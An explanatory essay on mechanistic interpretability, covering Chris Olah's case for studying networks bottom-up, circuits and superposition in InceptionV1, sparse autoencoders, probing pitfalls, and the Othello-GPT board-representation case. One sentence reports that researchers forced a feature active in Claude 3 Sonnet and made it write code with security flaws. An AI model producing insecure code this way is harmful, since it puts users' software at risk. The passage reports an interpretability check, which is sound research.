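# Studying neural networks from the bottom up: why what training finds may differ from what people expect

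## What does it mean to study a neural network from the bottom up?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input (such as a photograph or a stretch of text) into an output (such as a label or a guess at the next word). It does this by passing numbers through layers of simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Nearly all of today's AI systems, including chatbots, are neural networks. Programmers write the general form of the calculation, but an automatic procedure sets the numbers inside it during training. There may be many billions of these numbers, and everything the network can do depends on them. The people who train a network usually cannot explain how it reaches its answers.

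Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how neural networks work. Researchers in one branch, mechanistic interpretability, try to work out the step-by-step method a network uses. In top-down study, a researcher starts from a concept or hypothesis of their own and looks for it in the network. In bottom-up study, the researcher starts from the network's parts and works towards an account of what they do. Chris Olah, who helped to found the field and leads a research team at the AI company Anthropic, argues for working bottom-up because he thinks people are poor at guessing what training will have produced.

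### How a network comes by its method

A single neuron does very little. It multiplies each number arriving from the layer before by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total if that is above zero (otherwise it passes on zero):

*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The *x*'s are the incoming numbers, and *b* is a constant that shifts the threshold. Some networks use a different last step, but the idea is the same. Weights, including *b*, are the numbers that training sets. For example, one might determine how strongly a neuron for wheels excites a neuron for cars. Activations, such as *a* in the formula, are the numbers the network computes from an input. A neuron "fires" when its activation is high. The wheel neuron might have an activation of 8 for a photograph of a lorry and 0 for a photograph of a lake.

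Training starts from random weights, so the first answers are worthless. Gradient descent is the procedure that improves them. The computer runs some examples through the network, scores the error with a formula *L*, and works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would have made the error smaller. Then it nudges all the weights at once:

new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

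Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and *η* is a small step size. If raising a weight slightly would have raised the error, the computer lowers it slightly, then moves on to the next examples. For a language model, *L* measures how badly the network predicted the next word. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the connections as starting out random and shifting as the model repeatedly tries to predict the next word.

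People choose a neural network's architecture (how many layers there are, and what connects to what), its training data, and its objective, which is the error formula. In a November 2024 interview, part of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah compared the architecture to a scaffold and the objective to a light, with the network's inner workings growing along the scaffold towards the light. But the update rule contains nothing about wheels, ears or grammar. It changes each weight to lower the error, and the resulting arrangement of weights is the network's method. Someone who had made all three choices would still have to look inside the network to learn how it tells a dog from a cat. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, makes a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), saying that you can water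 a tomato plant and weed around it and still have no idea how it works.

Olah also compares neural networks with compiled software. A programmer normally writes source code, with named variables, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the long string of instructions that the machine runs. Training goes straight from the objective to the finished weights, with no source code in between, as Olah pointed out in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). In an informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to the binary, the architecture to the processor, the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs, and a neuron (or a combination of neurons) to a variable.

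The comparison shows that a weight of 0.7 between two neurons means nothing until one knows what makes those neurons fire, just as a line like *y* = *x* + 5 means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what *x* and *y* stand for. It also suggests why watching inputs and outputs isn't enough. Even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, roughly 10³⁰, which is too many to test. The weights are a far shorter description of the same behaviour, provided someone can read them.

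### A car detector and its parts

The standard example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons that was state of the art in 2015 and is now obsolete. Olah's team, then at OpenAI, spent thousands of hours studying its individual neurons, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes what they learned.

The basic unit of bottom-up study is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally. InceptionV1 has neurons that fire for curved edges at a particular angle, for floppy ears, and for dogs' heads facing left, although nobody had labelled these in the training pictures. The term is hard to define. Requiring a feature to be a property that a human can put into words would rule out in advance any features that people don't understand. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units that a network's activations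 can be broken into, though he admits that this is fuzzier.

A circuit is a set of features joined by weights that together carry out a computation. For example, one neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 fires for cars, and we can see why from its weights. The network slides each neuron across the picture, so the weights between two neurons form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position. For the car neuron, the weights from window detectors are strong towards the top of the grid and those from wheel detectors towards the bottom, while a detector for car bodies contributes in between and below. Anyone who knows what the earlier neurons respond to can therefore read the weights as a recipe for detecting cars. Olah calls it simple and crude, but it is still an algorithm that the network learned without anyone writing it.

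So far each feature has had its own neuron, but more generally a feature is a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons, such as 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of another. A representation of a property is linear if a weighted sum of activations measures how much of the property is present. In a famous example, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues turned words into lists of numbers and found that the list for "king", minus the list for "man", plus the list for "woman", is close to the list for "queen". One can choose weights by hand that work without linear representations. For example, a neuron's activation might mean one thing between 1 and 2 and something unrelated between 3 and 4. But Olah told the Lex Fridman Podcast that everything he had seen in naturally trained networks was consistent with linear representations, though he thought the question was still open for some very small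 models.

The layer after the car neuron spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly fire for dogs, instead of forming a better car neuron. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. They don't think the network has simply failed to separate cars from dogs, because the previous layer had a neuron for cars alone.

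Two neurons define a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. But in small artificial experiments that Olah described in his talk, networks packed five features into two dimensions, provided that each feature was rarely present. Suppose the five directions point outwards at equal angles of 72 degrees. If one feature is present with strength 1, a weighted sum along its own direction gives 1, the sums for its two neighbours give 0.31, and the other two give −0.81. A threshold of 0.4 therefore picks out the right feature. If two features that are not neighbours appear together, each gives a sum of 0.19, while the absent feature between them gives 0.62, so the same threshold misses both and wrongly detects the absent one. Superposition causes few such errors as long as these coincidences are rare, and cars and dogs' heads seldom occupy the same patch of a photograph. It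 works better with more neurons, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A network is harder to understand when a single neuron responds to several different things. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

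### Probing for cars, or cataloguing everything

Suppose a researcher wants to know what the later layer with the dog neurons represents. The top-down way is to train a probe, a small model that reads a property chosen by the researcher from a network's activations. For "car", the researcher might collect 1,000 photographs with a car and 1,000 without, record the layer's activations for each, and fit a weighted sum that is positive for the first group and negative for the second. If the sum also sorts new photographs correctly, the layer contains information about cars in linear form. This would probably work despite the dog neurons, since a weighted sum can combine any number of neurons. But the researcher learns only about cars, and would miss a property that they had no word for or had never thought of. A good score also doesn't show that the network itself uses the direction that the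 probe found.

Studying a neural network from the bottom up means going through a layer and working out what makes each neuron fire. Researchers collect the photographs that excite the neuron most, generate an artificial image that excites it strongly, test the resulting guess on new pictures, and then follow the weights to see what feeds the neuron and what it feeds. Olah et al. (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, took this approach to sort the neurons of the first five layers into families. The work is slow, but it reveals features that nobody would have thought to look for. The team's example is "high-low frequency detectors", neurons that fire when one side of an image patch is full of fine detail and the other is smooth. These confused the team at first, but in retrospect they seem a sensible way to detect the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

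But a neuron-by-neuron catalogue can also miss things. Someone who works through the later layer will label each dog neuron "dog" and may well miss the car, which the probe would have detected. So bottom-up researchers needed a way to list directions rather than neurons, without naming the directions first.

Sparse autoencoders are their main answer. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Given a list of activations **a**, it looks for strengths *f* and directions **d** such that

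**a** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

and its training penalises both a poor match and the use of many non-zero strengths at once. Nobody tells it what the directions should mean, although it does presuppose that features are linear and that few are present at a time. When Olah's team tried one on a small, one-layer language model in 2023, they found directions for Arabic, for Hebrew and for Base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits. People (or, increasingly, other AI models) still have to look at what sets off each direction and give it a label.

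A label for part of a network is a guess, whether the work started from the bottom up or the top down. Researchers usually check it by intervening, which means changing activations or weights to see whether the effects match the explanation. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's production models, that seemed to represent security flaws in code. When they forced it active, Claude began to write code with such flaws. The check on InceptionV1's curve neurons was more demanding. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes how researchers used their understanding of these neurons to set the weights of a new network by hand. The new network's neurons responded to test curves much as the trained ones did. It's hard to see how a badly wrong account could have passed that test, but an incomplete one could have, and the team had said in 2020 that the trained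 circuit also contained many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

### "Gradient descent is smarter than you"

The attitude behind this work owes more to biology than to engineering. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, Olah said that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could recognise pictures and translate between languages, biologists would be fighting each other for the right to study it. Olah (2021), in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, compared interpretability researchers to the early anatomists who carried out the first dissections and described what they found before anyone had the organising principles. He told readers to take the analogies with a big grain of salt, but he has kept the central one. Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*,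 a speech at the Vatican, again described AI models as grown, unlike a bridge or an aeroplane.

Researchers have drawn different lessons from biology. Naomi Saphra, another interpretability researcher, told Quanta Magazine that the field should learn from evolution and explain a network by the training that shaped it. Olah and colleagues mostly took a standard of evidence from the comparison. They proposed to study a network as a natural scientist studies an organism, making claims about it that could turn out false. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights.

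Their experience with InceptionV1 pushed them the same way. They had expected a mess, but among other things they found a circuit that detects dogs' heads. Over several layers, it keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, each of which suppresses the other, and then merges them into neurons that fire for both. This is more elaborate than the easy method, which is to check for eyes, fur and a snout regardless of where each part sits. The team wrote that they were somewhat surprised that gradient descent could learn such a circuit.

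On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024, Olah said that people in mechanistic interpretability tend to think that "gradient descent is smarter than you". He argued that researchers have to study these models only because nobody knew how to write them in the first place, and that gradient descent comes up with better solutions than people do. He said this leads to "a kind of humility". Researchers should work from the bottom up to discover what is in a model, rather than assume that a particular thing will be there. Sparse autoencoders appeal to him partly for this reason. One could assume that a language model has a feature for the programming language PHP and search for it, he said, but his team would rather use the autoencoder to find out which features are there.

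Olah still makes a guess about what is inside a network when he assumes that features are linear. He thinks the assumption is worth pursuing as far as possible, even if it eventually proves wrong. He compares it to the caloric theory, which held that heat is a fluid. The theory was wrong, but Olah says the engineers who developed the first combustion engines believed it, and their engines worked.

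## What is the argument, and which of its steps can be doubted?

Olah gave his case for bottom-up study in a few sentences of an interview. Spelled out in full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People train neural networks to do tasks that nobody knows how to program.
2. Training selects for low error, whether or not people would find the resulting method natural.
3. So people's guesses about a network's method are unreliable.
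4. Someone who searches for one guessed mechanism can seem to find it even when the guess is wrong, and will miss whatever they did not look for.
5. So researchers should look at what is in a network before deciding what to look for.

Step 1 is mostly safe. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also argued in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0* that for many real-world problems, it is much easier to collect examples of the right behaviour than to write the program. In a later post, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), he added that training works best where a computer can score each attempt automatically. But many tasks that are easy to score are also easy to program. Researchers have trained small networks to do arithmetic that takes one line of code, and the methods the networks learned still surprised the researchers. So a network's method can be surprising even when step 1 doesn't apply.

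Step 2 only describes the update rule, which neither favors nor penalizes methods that people find natural. InceptionV1, for example, learned to detect cars by looking for windows above wheels, which is about what most people would have suggested. Whether step 3 follows depends on what Olah's slogan, "gradient descent is smarter than you", means.

### Better, different or messy

Training might find methods that make fewer errors or need less computation than the ones people would find. It might find methods that people wouldn't have thought of but that may be no better. Or it might find methods that work but are messy, full of special cases and duplicated parts.

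Olah seems to have the first meaning in mind, since he says that gradient descent comes up with better solutions. Step 1 also needs something like this, since people train a network because it outperforms anything they could write. But a better method needn't be a different one. For example, a chess program might score a position by adding up points for pieces, king safety and so on. If training adjusted only the number of points for each, the program might become far stronger, but anyone who had guessed that it adds up such points would still be right. Step 3 needs the methods to be different, whether they are better or worse.

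Some evidence supports the messy reading. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and gives its colour, so the researchers could display each neuron's behaviour as a picture. One network came from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked, with no target in mind. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the finished skull. The Picbreeder network is fairly orderly inside, whereas the trained one splits what should be a single idea into disconnected pieces and tangles together things that should be separate. Kumar and colleagues compare this to spaghetti code.

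This is a toy task, and the extension to large models is only a hypothesis. Still, gradient descent clearly did not find the most elegant method available on it.

A mess is a problem for step 5 as well as for people who guess, because looking first helps only if people can make sense of what they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that when a network has learned to handle new inputs, and hasn't just memorised its training data, people can understand the algorithm it learned. They present this as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it. So the full argument needs methods that are too strange for people to guess but orderly enough for people to recognise on sight. This is possible, but steps 1 and 2 don't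 guarantee it.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) makes a related and better-known argument about how to build AI. He concludes from 70 years of research that general methods which exploit growing computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In his words, "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, he says, researchers built in what they knew about the task, which helped at first, but then progress levelled off and others eventually overtook them with large-scale search or learning.

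Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, replied that the history is more complicated. Sutton treats Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a victory for search. Deep Blue did examine about 200 million positions per second, but it judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. For example, a rook blocked by a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn got about half the credit it would get for an open file. Deep Blue's builders considered this rule critical in the second game of the match.

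Nielsen accepts that AlphaZero, which taught itself chess from the rules alone, supports Sutton's view. But he guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, and he complains that "ultimately" could mean 5 years or 100. He also cites a suggestion by Danilo Rezende of DeepMind that the lesson applies mainly where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. In some areas of physics, researchers have found that learning is nearly hopeless unless they build in the known symmetries.

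Chess has since moved most of the way towards Sutton's view. Version 16.1 of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, removed the handwritten evaluation rules in 2024 and relied entirely on neural networks to judge positions. But its developers still give the networks hints. In 2026 they added features for pairs of pawns to Stockfish 19 and reported that this made the engine stronger.

Even if Sutton is right about all of this, his lesson is about performance, and an idea that is useless for building a system can still be a correct description of one. Sutton mentions that early researchers treated vision as a search for edges, and that the field has since discarded this approach. Yet when Olah's team looked inside InceptionV1, they found edge detectors that had formed in training without anyone building them in. Anyone who had guessed that the network would detect edges would have been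 right, even though it was a mistake to build edges in by hand.

Sutton also calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and says that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. He is giving advice on what to build into AI, but if trained networks are that complex too, Olah's bottom-up approach will fail along with guesswork.

Some people cite the Bitter Lesson against interpretability, arguing that whatever researchers learn from it will be one more piece of human knowledge that raw computing power overtakes. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers that researchers can study a network without building human ideas into the next one. His example is how language models track word order. Researchers studied the existing scheme, found where it failed, and replaced it with others that helped models handle much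 longer texts. I find this a convincing defense of the usefulness of analysis, but it doesn't show that bottom-up analysis works best.

### Recognising what nobody could write

Step 3 is weakest where it relies on step 1. People may be unable to program a task because it involves too much detail, even though they know roughly how to do it. For example, nobody could write by hand all the weights InceptionV1 uses to recognise cars in every colour and lighting, but "windows above wheels" is still a good guess at how it does this.

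People can also recognise things they could never have produced. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had failed to do this for eighty years, but on the day of the announcement, nine of them published a paper that checked the argument and put it into a form others could follow.

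The comparison makes interpretability look easier than it is, because a proof, unlike a list of weights, is written for readers. But Park also mentions a small network that learned to add in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. It used Fourier transforms, which represent patterns as combinations of waves. According to Park, researchers could decode this method only because they knew what Fourier structure looks like.

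If people are better at recognising methods than at inventing them, that is a reason to look at the network first. But researchers needed their own concepts to recognise the network's method, which weakens the stronger conclusion that they should put those concepts aside.

Some guesses are also better than others, because networks find some computations much easier than others. *Software 2.0* points out that a typical network builds everything from weighted sums and cut-offs at zero, and that it does the same amount of work for every input. This rules out a lot. For instance, the usual method for finding the largest number that divides two others is to divide the larger by the smaller, then divide the smaller by the remainder, and carry on until nothing is left over. For numbers below 1,000 this can take up to 14 divisions, one after another. A four-layer network has hardly any room for that,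 so a researcher can all but dismiss the idea without looking inside. (A language model that writes out its working runs the whole network again for every word, so the limit applies to each run and not to the full answer.)

Olah himself uses this kind of reasoning to support his assumption that features are linear. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that non-linear representations would be inefficient to compute with. So step 3 seems too strong. Guesses based on how a person would do the task deserve more suspicion than guesses based on what a network can compute efficiently.

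### How a wrong guess passes a test

Step 4 is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a researcher's guess has a 5% chance of being right, and that right guesses pass the researcher's test 95% of the time while wrong ones pass 30% of the time. I made these numbers up, and nobody has measured the real ones. Out of 1,000 such guesses, 50 are right, and about 48 of those pass. The other 950 are wrong, and 285 of those pass. So most of the guesses that pass are wrong:

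P(right, given a pass) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 0.14

A pass raises the chance that a guess is right from 5% to only about 14%. Even if every right guess passed, that figure would be only 15%. Reducing how often wrong guesses pass helps much more. If that rate falls from 30% to 5%, a pass raises the chance to 50%, and if it falls to 1%, to 83%. The table shows the chance that a guess is right once it has passed, for different starting points.

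| Chance before the test | Wrong guesses pass 30% of the time | Wrong guesses pass 5% of the time | Wrong guesses pass 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 50% | 83% |
| 25% | 51% | 86% | 97% |
| 50% | 76% | 95% | 99% |

A researcher can move down the table by looking first, which gives a better starting guess, or move right by using a sharper test. A long shot that passes the sharpest test here is more credible (83%) than an even bet that passes the bluntest (76%). So step 4 gives people who start from a hypothesis a reason to use sharper tests, but not necessarily to abandon that approach.

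*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a real example of a sharper test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that a standard analysis picked out parts of its brain as responding to them. In the paper's own experiment, researchers trained probes to tell from the activations of BERT, an older language model, whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The probes did much better than chance at every layer, which many people would count as a pass. The researchers then trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. None of the real BERT's layers did significantly better than the copies. Probes can work on the copies because even random weights turn different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn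 for itself that "awful" goes with bad reviews.

Some results pass this test. When the researchers probed for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. Karpathy's essay repeats a joke by the speech researcher Fred Jelinek, that his system improved every time he fired a linguist, but BERT seems to have learned the linguists' categories anyway, although a probe can't show that BERT uses them. The test also takes little compute, because a trained network only has to beat all of 20 random copies for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level.

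Intervening on a network can mislead researchers too. In one popular method, a researcher writes down an algorithm and looks for where the network stores each of its variables. They then replace one stored value with the value from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if the researcher may use any mapping between activations and variables, however complicated. They also got a perfect score on language models with random weights, on a task that requires working out who receives something in a sentence. In the example above, wrong guesses would then always pass, so a pass would leave the 5% unchanged. Allowing only linear mappings avoids this, but then the result depends on the network storing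 its variables linearly.

Researchers who work from the bottom up have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in random networks. The paper exempts exploratory work from its demands because exploration is meant to generate hypotheses. But a hypothesis based on observation needs testing as much as one based on theory alone, preferably on data that wasn't used to form it.

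The other half of step 4 gives better support for looking first. A sharper test rules out wrong guesses, but it can't reveal a mechanism that nobody thought to test for. It can even mislead researchers, because a slightly wrong guess will fail a strict test and they may conclude that there is nothing there. Something close to this happened with Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from a board game. Simple probes missed its representation of the board because researchers had labelled the squares in the wrong terms.

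## How did the wrong labels hide the board inside Othello-GPT?

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. It starts with four discs in the centre, and black and white take turns adding one. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can change squares on the far side of the board, and a disc may change colour many times in a game.

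In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal moves in Othello. They called it Othello-GPT because it has the same type of architecture as the GPT language models, though it is much smaller, with about 25 million weights. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The data included no description of the board, colours or rules, or even the fact that C4 is next to B4.

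The network's top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time before training and only 0.01% of the time after. Memorising games can't explain the improvement, because another copy, trained without the quarter of possible games that open at C5, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

To test whether the network was keeping track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square from the activations as black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong. Similar probes got about 27% wrong on a network with random weights, so training seemed to have added very little. The researchers then added a layer of neurons to the probe, which let it compute things that a weighted sum can't. The error fell to 1.7% on the trained network but was still about 25% on the random one.

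They also checked that the network used what the probe had found. They paused the network partway through its calculation, adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one disc with its colour changed, and let the network finish. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. The edits reduced the average number of these errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

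Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT has an internal board and uses it to choose moves, which still looks right. They also concluded that the representation seemed "nonlinear in an essential way". The second conclusion conflicted with the expectation of Olah and others that networks store features as directions.

### A neuron that changed sides

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, was suspicious of the second conclusion because the methods seemed too powerful to him, as he explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. A flexible probe can itself compute the answer from simpler information, and someone who really understands a network should be able to edit it by simpler means. So he spent about 20 hours, mostly over a weekend in 2023, studying Othello-GPT's internals.

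Nanda began with two games that were identical except for the last move. In one, the square C0 was a legal next move, and in the other it wasn't (he numbers the columns from 0). He then copied activations from one run of the network into the other to see which ones mattered. Copying the activation of a single neuron, number 1393 in layer 5, restored about three quarters of the difference in the network's prediction for C0.

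When Nanda looked at the positions where this neuron fired most strongly, the pattern depended on whose turn it was. On black's turns, D1 was white and E2 was black, and on white's turns the colours were swapped. This makes sense if the neuron responds to whose discs they are rather than to their colour, since D1 always belongs to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move. The neuron also seems to require that C0 is empty. The three squares are adjacent on a diagonal, so under these conditions a disc placed at C0 would trap the one at D1. The neuron therefore detects one way for C0 to be a legal move, whichever player is about to move.

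This made Nanda suspect that linear probes had failed because the players take turns. He trained a linear probe on black's turns only, and it predicted the board almost perfectly. It also worked reasonably well on white's turns if he swapped its predictions of black and white. If the network had stored colours, the probe should have worked without the swap.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the idea more thoroughly in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Wattenberg also co-wrote the original paper. The table gives the percentage of squares that each type of probe read correctly, from the earliest point they measured in the network (*x*⁰) to the latest (*x*⁷).

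| Point in the network | Linear probe, black/white/empty | Non-linear probe, black/white/empty | Linear probe, mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*⁰ | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| *x*¹ | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| *x*² | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| *x*³ | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| *x*⁴ | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| *x*⁵ | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| *x*⁶ | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| *x*⁷ | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, the simpler probe beats the more powerful one at every point. Editing became simpler too. To turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the mover's own, the researchers just added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer:

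**x**′ = **x** + *α***d**

Here **x** is the list of activations, **d** is the direction and *α* sets the size of the push. The results below are average errors in the predicted moves over 1,000 test positions.

| Edit | No edit made | Non-linear method | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change whose disc it is | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and also got nearly perfect edits from them.

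Other parts of the network also became easier to interpret. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (the parts that bring in information from earlier moves) that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. The network has already computed which squares are empty after the attention step of its first layer. They also found directions for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting one of these directions made the network's predictions fit a board on which that disc hadn't flipped, although less closely than with the other edits. Errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

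### Why a weighted sum could not find the colours

Suppose the network stores two numbers that matter for the colour of a disc. Let *s* be +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. Let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. If we write black as +1 and white as −1, the colour is the product of the two:

colour = *s* × *m*

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | *s* | *m* | *s* × *m* |
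|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | Opponent | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Player to move | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

A linear probe computes *as* + *bm* + *k* for fixed numbers *a*, *b* and *k*, and outputs "black" if the total is positive. To get both black rows right, it needs *a* + *b* + *k* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0. Adding these gives 2*k* > 0. To get both white rows right, it needs *a* − *b* + *k* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *k* < 0, and adding these gives 2*k* < 0. But *k* can't be both positive and negative, so no linear probe can get all four rows right.

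The probe could get three of the four cases right, for example by outputting "black" only when *s* and *m* are both +1, but the usual training method doesn't produce such a probe. If the four cases are equally common, half of all discs are black whether *s* is +1 or −1, and the same is true of *m*, so neither number alone helps predict the colour. Because the usual error formula penalises confident mistakes, the probe's error is lowest when it ignores both numbers and gives black and white equal odds.

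A probe with one extra layer of neurons has no such trouble. Two neurons are enough:

max(0, *s* + *m*) + max(0, −*s* − *m*)

This is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda guesses that the original non-linear probes learned something like this. If so, the probe did the multiplication, and the network stored only the two simpler facts.

It may seem odd that the linear probes still scored 75% if they could barely read colours at all. The reason is that almost half the squares are empty. Li and colleagues report that a probe which always answers "empty" is wrong 52.95% of the time, so about 47% of squares are empty, averaged over a game. Telling empty squares from filled ones is easy for a linear probe, because a square outside the centre is filled if and only if its name appears in the list of moves. A probe that does this perfectly and tosses a coin for the colour of every disc would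 score

0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 0.735

or 73.5%. It can do slightly better by guessing the colour of whoever moved last, since that player has just added a disc and flipped others, and so tends to have a little more than half of the discs. If this guess is right 53% of the time, the total is 75%. The linear probes in the original paper reached 79.6%, so they must have picked up some other hints about colour, but they were still a long way from reading the board.

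A recent re-test supports this explanation. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe score with the score that simple facts about the input would predict. Garg finds that knowing where the players have placed discs accounts for the linear probe's 74% accuracy on the black/white labels. The mine/theirs probe reaches 99%, far more than those facts would predict.

The original measurements were correct. Othello-GPT doesn't store colours linearly, and Nanda and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the earlier ones. The mistake was to infer that the board isn't stored linearly because the colours aren't. Nanda and colleagues give a similar example from Wattenberg. A network that calculates gravity might have a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a non-linear representation of distance but a linear representation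 of squared distance, which is what Newton's law uses.

### Did looking at neurons solve the problem, or did theory?

The case is good evidence for Olah's warning about searching for what you expect to find. Black and white are the obvious labels to anyone watching a game of Othello, but they misled researchers about how the network stores the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

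More rigorous versions of the usual tests wouldn't have caught the mistake. Li and colleagues had compared their probes with a random network and backed them up with edits, which is more than many probing studies do. But on any given turn, changing a disc from white to black also changes its owner, so the edits could succeed whether the network stored colour or ownership. An account in terms of colour therefore passed almost as well (0.12 errors) as one in terms of ownership (0.10). Comparing black's turns with white's separated the two, but Nanda thought of doing this only after he had seen a neuron reverse.

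But Nanda did come to the network with expectations. He already thought that networks store features as directions, and his best guess was that the non-linear probe was building the board out of simpler, linear features. Without that belief, he might have had no reason to doubt a paper whose edits worked so well.

Olah had expected the same. Nanda reports, apparently second-hand, that before the result was known, Olah had recorded a prediction that the probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation. Wattenberg thought the representation itself was non-linear, but Olah turned out to be right. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah still lists what he calls the "Li-Nanda exchange" among the evidence for linear representations. Nanda calls it moderate evidence, which seems fair for one small network.

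The theory predicted the form of the answer and gave Nanda a reason to keep looking, but nothing in his account suggests that Olah had predicted the labels. Nanda worked out what the network was tracking by looking at neurons. He first thought of the two sides as the "next" and "previous" player, and Olah suggested the clearer "mine" and "theirs".

Someone might have guessed the right labels without looking inside the network. Nanda compares his work to the neuroscience of an alien, but he also says that in hindsight "mine" and "theirs" are far more natural labels for a network that predicts moves for both players. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes, the legal moves stay the same. A network that stores ownership can therefore use one set of detectors for both players, while one that stores colours would need two sets, or some way of combining colour with whose turn it is.

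Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu made much the same argument from the rules of the game in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023). They then trained their own eight-layer network and found that linear probes read at most 75.8% of squares correctly with the old labels and 99.5% with the new ones. In an earlier version, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang describe their starting point as "a priori principles" about what a reasonable representation would be. This is only a partial success for top-down reasoning, because they cite Nanda's post in the later paper and the argument is much easier to make once you know the answer.

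A mistake like this was also unusually easy to correct in Othello-GPT. The list of moves determines the true board, so Nanda could relabel millions of positions exactly as soon as he had the idea. There are no such exact labels for most of what a large language model represents. Nanda warns that generalising from Othello to language is speculative.

### What is still unexplained

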